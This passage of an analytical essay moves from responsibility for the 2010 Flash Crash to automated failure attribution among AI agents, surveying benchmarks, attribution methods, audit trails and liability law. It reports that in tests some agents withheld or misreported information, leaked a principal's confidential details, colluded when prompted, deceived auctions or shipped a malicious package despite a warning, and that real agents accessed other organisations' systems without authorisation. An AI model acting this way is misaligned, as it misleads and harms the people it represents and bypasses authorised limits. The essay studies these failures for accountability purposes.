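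Perrow did not excuse regulators either. According to *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), he faulted the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for being too close to the industry, depending too much on particular legislators and having too few inspectors. These are ordinary management failures, and his criticism seems to draw little on his ideas about complexity and coupling.

HuffPost argues that regulators preferred to blame a mutual fund because blaming the market's structure would have made them partly responsible. It compares Sarao to a reckless driver who causes a huge pile-up on a road that the transport department has failed to maintain. The comparison is useful because it allows both the driver and the department to be at fault. The claim about regulators' motives is weaker, since the joint report criticised parts of the market's structure, including stub quotes.

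A system explanation can implicate powerful people or excuse them, depending on whether investigators ask who made the system that way. Thompson thinks the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks stopped too soon. It declined to assign individual blame and listed general faults such as a "failure of imagination", which left reformers unsure whose job needed to change. Dissenting members of the inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, objected that it named so many culprits that readers could not tell which ones were important.

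Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposes asking people to answer for specific mistakes instead of the whole disaster. An investigator of the 6 May crash could ask who chose a selling program with no price limit, who decided that a one-cent stub quote satisfied a market maker's duty to quote, and who let regulators go without records identifying the customers behind share trades. Each question is much easier to answer than who caused a trillion-dollar fall. Thompson accepts that the answers may not account for all the harm, because a disaster can be far larger than the sum of the faults behind it.

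For this reason, Thompson also wants institutions to assign named people to watch for structural defects and correct them. If they fail and another disaster follows, it will be clear whom to hold responsible, even if many people contributed to it. These overseers need both knowledge of the industry and independence from it, which are hard to combine because the people who know an industry best usually come from it.

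## What the crash shows about attributing failures among AI agents

AI researchers cite the Flash Crash as an early example of what could go wrong among AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and then acts through tools such as a web browser. When a group of agents fails, its developers, much like the investigators of 2010, have to work out which agent, action or interaction caused the failure. Computer scientists call this task failure attribution, and they have tried to automate it since 2025.

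### The crash as a precedent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the crash to illustrate "destabilising dynamics", in which systems that react to one another run out of control. They write that trading algorithms entered an unexpected feedback loop. The evidence for this loop is incomplete because we don't know for certain whether rising volume made the fund company's program sell faster.

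They write in their case study that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it, and they cite the 2017 paper by Kirilenko and colleagues. That wording is closer to the economists' 2014 draft than to the published paper, whose claim is narrower.

Hammond and colleagues also say that trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before because high-frequency algorithms were present. This explanation is too simple, at least for the E-mini, where high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of the volume during the plunge, roughly their usual share. If total volume rose eightfold and their share stayed the same, everyone else's trading must have risen about eightfold too.

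A footnote to the case study describes another mechanism, which better fits part of what happened that afternoon. Agents with similar strategies may all act at once because they are responding to the same signal, as many firms did when they paused trading on 6 May. According to the footnote, such problems could grow if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of agents that seem different.

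Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken a society's resilience until some event sets off a catastrophe. Chin writes that one large E-mini order and later selling by high-frequency algorithms triggered the fall, but leaves out the thin order book and the buyers who withdrew. These would support the argument better than the order does, because Chin's point is that a system can grow fragile for years before it fails in minutes. Since the market recovered within half an hour and the exchange was able to halt trading, the crash is weak evidence that people could permanently lose control, though it is good evidence that automation can create hidden fragility.

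Neither account mentions Sarao, and Chin classes gradual loss of control as unintentional. A failure among AI agents could also include a participant who deceives the others but has little effect on the outcome. Investigators would then need to identify the deception without treating it as the whole explanation.

### From a failed run to a named agent

Most work on automated attribution follows a method set out in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). An investigator, usually another language model, receives the log of a run in which a team of agents failed at a task. It has to name one agent and the step where that agent made the decisive error.

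Suppose a user asks a team of agents for the population of the city where an author was born. At step 3, a web agent opens the page for a different city with the same name. At step 5, a writing agent copies that city's population into its answer, and at step 7, a checking agent approves it.

An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The steps before it stay as they were, and the later ones adjust to the correction. In symbols, let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error by agent *i* at step *t* of run τ is decisive if

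Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with that step corrected) = 0

This is the but-for test, applied to one step at a time. If several errors pass, the earliest one counts, so the web agent at step 3 gets the blame. *DCFA* (2026) describes the task similarly. Choosing the earliest error makes sense because errors often spread through later exchanges before anyone can see them, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains.

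Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then gave the logs to language models in several ways. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent responsible for the failure, while showing it one step at a time usually worked best for finding the step. The best method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, the models almost never found the right step.

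Results have since improved. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) start from the step where the failure becomes visible and work backwards, tracing which steps used information from which others. Their method selects up to four suspect steps, then asks a language model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. It found the right step in half of the runs from automatically generated systems and about a third of the runs from the hand-built system.

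The second figure was 3.45 percentage points above the previous best, but with only 58 such runs, that is a gain of two correct answers. Liao and colleagues got these results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Stronger models may do better, although three newer ones they tried did worse.

The Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs and outputs, along with software for rerunning the systems.

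| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

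Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, partly because Chen and colleagues define the decisive step differently from Who&When. They look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later agent had the job of catching an error and missed it, that agent is responsible. In the population example, they would blame the checking agent at step 7, whereas the web agent at step 3 is responsible under Who&When's rule.

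Given the same facts and the same beliefs about what would have happened otherwise, people applying the two rules can still disagree about whether to blame the agent that introduced a problem or the one that should have contained it. People disagreed about the crash in a similar way, with some blaming the fund company and others blaming the intermediaries for withdrawing. A high score on either benchmark therefore partly reflects a method's agreement with a convention about blame.

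Experts also disagree when nobody gives them such a convention. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently review 289 runs and mark every step they thought had helped cause a failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. Sometimes they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code.

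In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and they rank steps by how many experts marked them. This is more candid than forcing the experts to agree. But a step with one vote may reflect a reasonable alternative explanation, an error that the other two experts missed, or a mistake by the expert who marked it. The number of votes also doesn't measure how much a step contributed to the failure.

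### Failures without a decisive error

All these methods look for steps where an agent did something wrong. A failure like the Flash Crash may not have one.

Suppose two sellers of the same book use pricing agents. Agent A charges 10% more than Agent B because its owner has better reviews. Agent B charges 5% less than Agent A to attract bargain hunters. Each rule is reasonable if the other seller's price doesn't change. Together they multiply B's price by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, in every round. If B starts at $20, it charges about $181 after 50 rounds.

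Correcting a price once does not prevent this. If someone resets B's price to $20 after ten rounds, it still reaches about $116 by the end. Changing either agent's rule can stop the rise, by having A charge only 5% more than B or having B undercut A by 10%. Each owner can therefore say that the other's agent caused the problem.

The definition in Who&When doesn't clearly identify a decisive step here. If the agents keep following the same rules after the correction, no step is decisive. If "adjusting" the later steps means making them all correct, the earliest price rise is decisive, although it was an ordinary increase of a few per cent. Liao and colleagues search for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, but they select the earliest step that starts or sustains the loop. Applying the definition to 6 May would also require a standard for what a high-frequency trader should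 have done instead of reselling its contracts, and the log can't provide one.

Classifying the failure avoids some of these difficulties. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a taxonomy called MAST with the help of six expert annotators. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 logs from seven kinds of system into 14 types of failure, which concern the system's design, misalignment between agents, or the checking of results. A label such as misalignment between agents can help a developer locate a problem in an exchange instead of in one agent, but it doesn't measure how much each agent contributed.

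Other researchers try to measure joint contributions. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns an agent many times from a chosen step and compares how often it fails. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redone. Both went wrong in the original run. Redoing one step while keeping the other error lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step appears to account for 70 percentage points, or 140 in total. Yet redoing both steps lowers the failure rate only to 9%, a drop of 91 points.

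The Shapley value removes the double counting by giving each step 45.5 points. In an artificial test with these odds, Shah estimated 44 and 45. Keeping one error while redoing the other step leaves a failure rate of 30%, 21 points above the 9% that remains when the agent redoes both. The two errors on their own account for 42 of the 91 points, and the other 49 arise only when they occur together. Seeing that figure would give a developer reason to examine how the two steps interact, which equal shares of 45.5 would not suggest.

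Shah tested the method only on artificial examples and on steps within one agent's run. Extending it to many agents would take a lot of computation, because sixteen agents form 65,536 possible groups and each group would need many reruns. In practice, researchers would have to test a sample of the groups.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also uses Shapley values to divide responsibility. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly scores whole agents, but one of its recurring errors is penalising agents unequally when they have jointly failed to meet a requirement. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) allows for several faulty agents in one run and identifies the type of error each made. This improves on blaming a single agent, but it still assumes that the agents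 responsible are faulty, and neither pricing agent is faulty.

### What investigators can see and rerun

A company that runs all the agents in a system can investigate a failure in ways that were impossible after the Flash Crash. Much of this advantage disappears when the agents have different owners.

| Evidence | Flash Crash | Agents with one owner | Agents with several owners |
|---|---|---|---|
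| Record of actions | Every E-mini trade by account, but poorer records for shares | A complete log, if the owner keeps one | Each owner has its own part |
| Instructions and code | Private to each firm | Available, though the model may be another company's | Private to each owner |
| Rerun with one participant changed | Impossible | Often possible | Possible only if the owners cooperate |

In tests by Chen and colleagues, reruns raised the share of correctly identified steps by only three percentage points. Their method reruns the system only from steps it has already flagged as possible causes, so it may never test the real cause. Shah adds that models running on a provider's servers can give different answers to identical inputs, even with settings meant to remove randomness. A single successful rerun therefore proves little. Reruns are also difficult when an agent has done something in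 the outside world, such as sending a payment.

Researchers could also learn more from successful runs, but Who&When contains only failures. If agents open the wrong web page just as often in successful runs, that error cannot by itself explain the failures. Perrow criticized accident investigators for the same omission. Chen and colleagues recorded 380 runs to obtain their 220 failures, so data for such comparisons exists.

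Agents with different owners are the closest parallel to a market. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own instructions, files and passwords, and acted for a different person or organisation. The tasks ranged from legal work to auctions. They identified 20 types of failure. In one, an agent reported that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. An outsider cannot tell this mistake from a deliberate lie without seeing the agents' private logs. The researchers could see these logs because they ran every agent themselves.

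Investigators of the Flash Crash faced a similar obstacle, since only the firms knew why they had stopped trading.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. If agents never do this, blaming the one that accepted a false claim in a given run is not very useful. A better remedy is to build a check into the system they communicate through.

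Whether a run failed can depend on whose interests one considers. In one test, two agents negotiating over a service outage agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the vendor's agent revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct. It failed the company it represented, even though the system as a whole succeeded.

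These were tests. As evidence of real consequences, Shekkizhar and colleagues mention recent incidents in which agents accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and cite OpenAI's 2026 account of one involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The test runs are the better comparison with 6 May, because unauthorised access is a different problem from a crash among programs that all follow their rules.

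Failures are also harder to attribute when agents share a model. Suppose ten agents built on the same language model vote on whether a contract is safe, and all of them misread the same clause. Replacing any one agent leaves nine wrong votes, so under the but-for test no single agent caused the failure. Rerunning the agents may produce the same mistake. The common cause is the model, whose developer may not appear in the log. Replacing the model in all ten agents at once would be a better test.

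Some evidence suggests that an agent's behaviour depends on the model it uses. When Shekkizhar and colleagues gave buyers' agents prompts that encouraged collusion, agents based on some models colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. Without such prompts, none colluded. In Wang and Saxena's trading simulations, too, some models deepened a crash and others did not. An investigator would therefore want to know which model each agent used, as well as who owned the agent.

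### Identifiers and shared records

Hammond and colleagues recommend giving AI agents unique identifiers, mainly so that the agents can build reputations. Identifiers would also help with attributing failures. Financial regulators have tried something similar with trading algorithms. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 requires traders to mark orders that come from an algorithm and to identify the algorithm. European rules that took effect in 2018 go further by distinguishing the algorithm that decided to trade from the one that carried out the order.

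That distinction would have been useful on 6 May, when the fund company decided to sell and its broker's algorithm reportedly did the selling. A tag would have shown which program placed each order, but not the program's disputed settings, such as whether it considered price. Identifiers for AI agents would have the same limitation unless they linked to a record of the agent's instructions, model and version at the time.

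The United States concentrated on linking records. Less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, and in 2012 it ordered the exchanges to create one. The system collects orders, changes, cancellations and trades in shares and options across the market, and links them to customers. This addresses Levin's complaint about share-trading records. Because the system includes cancelled orders, it also shows far more about withdrawals and possible spoofing than records of completed trades do.

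The audit trail would still have missed part of the crash because it does not cover futures, including the E-mini orders that started the plunge. It also records that a firm cancelled its orders but not why. A comparable system for AI agents would need to cover every platform on which the agents affect one another, and to record why they acted as well as what they did.

Agents' actions could be easier to trace than traders' orders. Orders on an exchange are anonymous and carry no record of what prompted them, but a message between agents could include the source of each claim and the authority for each request. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that final records often lost this history, so nobody could trace an action back to the instructions that authorised it. They recommend adding fields for it to the protocols that agents use. An agent could still fill in the fields falsely, so the platform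 would have to verify at least some of them.

Shared records also raise privacy problems, because a complete log of a negotiation would contain each side's highest or lowest acceptable price. Hammond and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that could prove certain facts about an agent without revealing everything else. Each owner could instead keep its own log in a common format and surrender it only after a serious failure, which is roughly how investigators obtain records after an accident. This would work only if owners could not alter the logs afterwards.

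Incident reports would help investigators find failures that recur across companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents involving their most advanced models. But the law concerns severe harms, so two ordinary pricing agents that overcharge customers would probably not qualify. The agents' developers might also never hear about the overcharging. The platform on which the agents traded would be much better placed to report it.

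### Duties when no agent is at fault

An agent can work as intended even when a person or company was careless in building it, using it or connecting it to other agents. In the pricing example, neither agent malfunctions, but several parties could have prevented the price from rising ninefold.

The developer could have tested the agent against other pricing agents, including copies of itself. Hammond and colleagues criticise testing AI systems in isolation when they will soon interact. However, a developer cannot test every combination, since other companies' agents are private and change over time. A reasonable duty might be to test against common types of agent and warn customers about known problems.

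The seller who deployed the agent could have set a maximum price. A limit of $40 would have stopped the loop within about 15 rounds. The duty to set such a limit is easy to define and meet, and critics faulted the fund company for a similar omission when it used a selling program with no price limit. It makes little sense to blame only the system when a deployer ignores such an obvious precaution.

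Unlike either seller's developer, the marketplace could see both prices. It could pause price changes when a price doubles within an hour, much as an exchange halts trading. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a group of agents crosses set limits. They also raise the possibility of limiting how many agents may interact or controlling when their models update.

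The tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues offer some support for placing duties on platforms. In a sealed-bid auction, a rule that awarded the sale to the highest authorised bid prevented deceptive agents from winning, without any other agent having to detect the deception. In another case, an agent responsible for security tried to block a malicious software package, but the agent in charge of the release was able to ship it anyway because the system did not require anyone to obey the warning.

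Chin argues that placing duties on those who can avoid harm at the lowest cost correctly directs attention to AI developers, but that considering only developers is not enough. When a failure arises from interactions among agents, the deployer or the platform can often prevent it at the lowest cost.

The law only partly addresses how to attribute failures among AI agents. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Causation is especially hard to prove when the evidence is in several companies' private logs. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence and allowed courts to presume a causal link in some cases, but in 2025 it decided to withdraw it.

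The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. A claimant must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. An agent that works well alone could therefore count as defective because of how it predictably behaves with others. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

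Even so, the directive would not help most victims of another flash crash, because it covers individuals for injury, property damage and data loss, but not for purely financial losses. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025 to make AI systems subject to federal product liability law. That would give claimants a clearer legal basis for suing the developer, though they would still have to show that the product caused the harm.

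Duties on platforms also have a limit, because agents may interact through many platforms or none. If the pricing agents sell through several marketplaces and copy each other's prices from public web pages, a pause on one marketplace will not stop them. The New York Stock Exchange's pauses on 6 May likewise did not stop trading on other exchanges. US exchanges must now apply the same price bands and pauses to a share wherever it trades. Operators of agent platforms would need a similar agreement and would have to decide which of them could trigger a pause on all the platforms.
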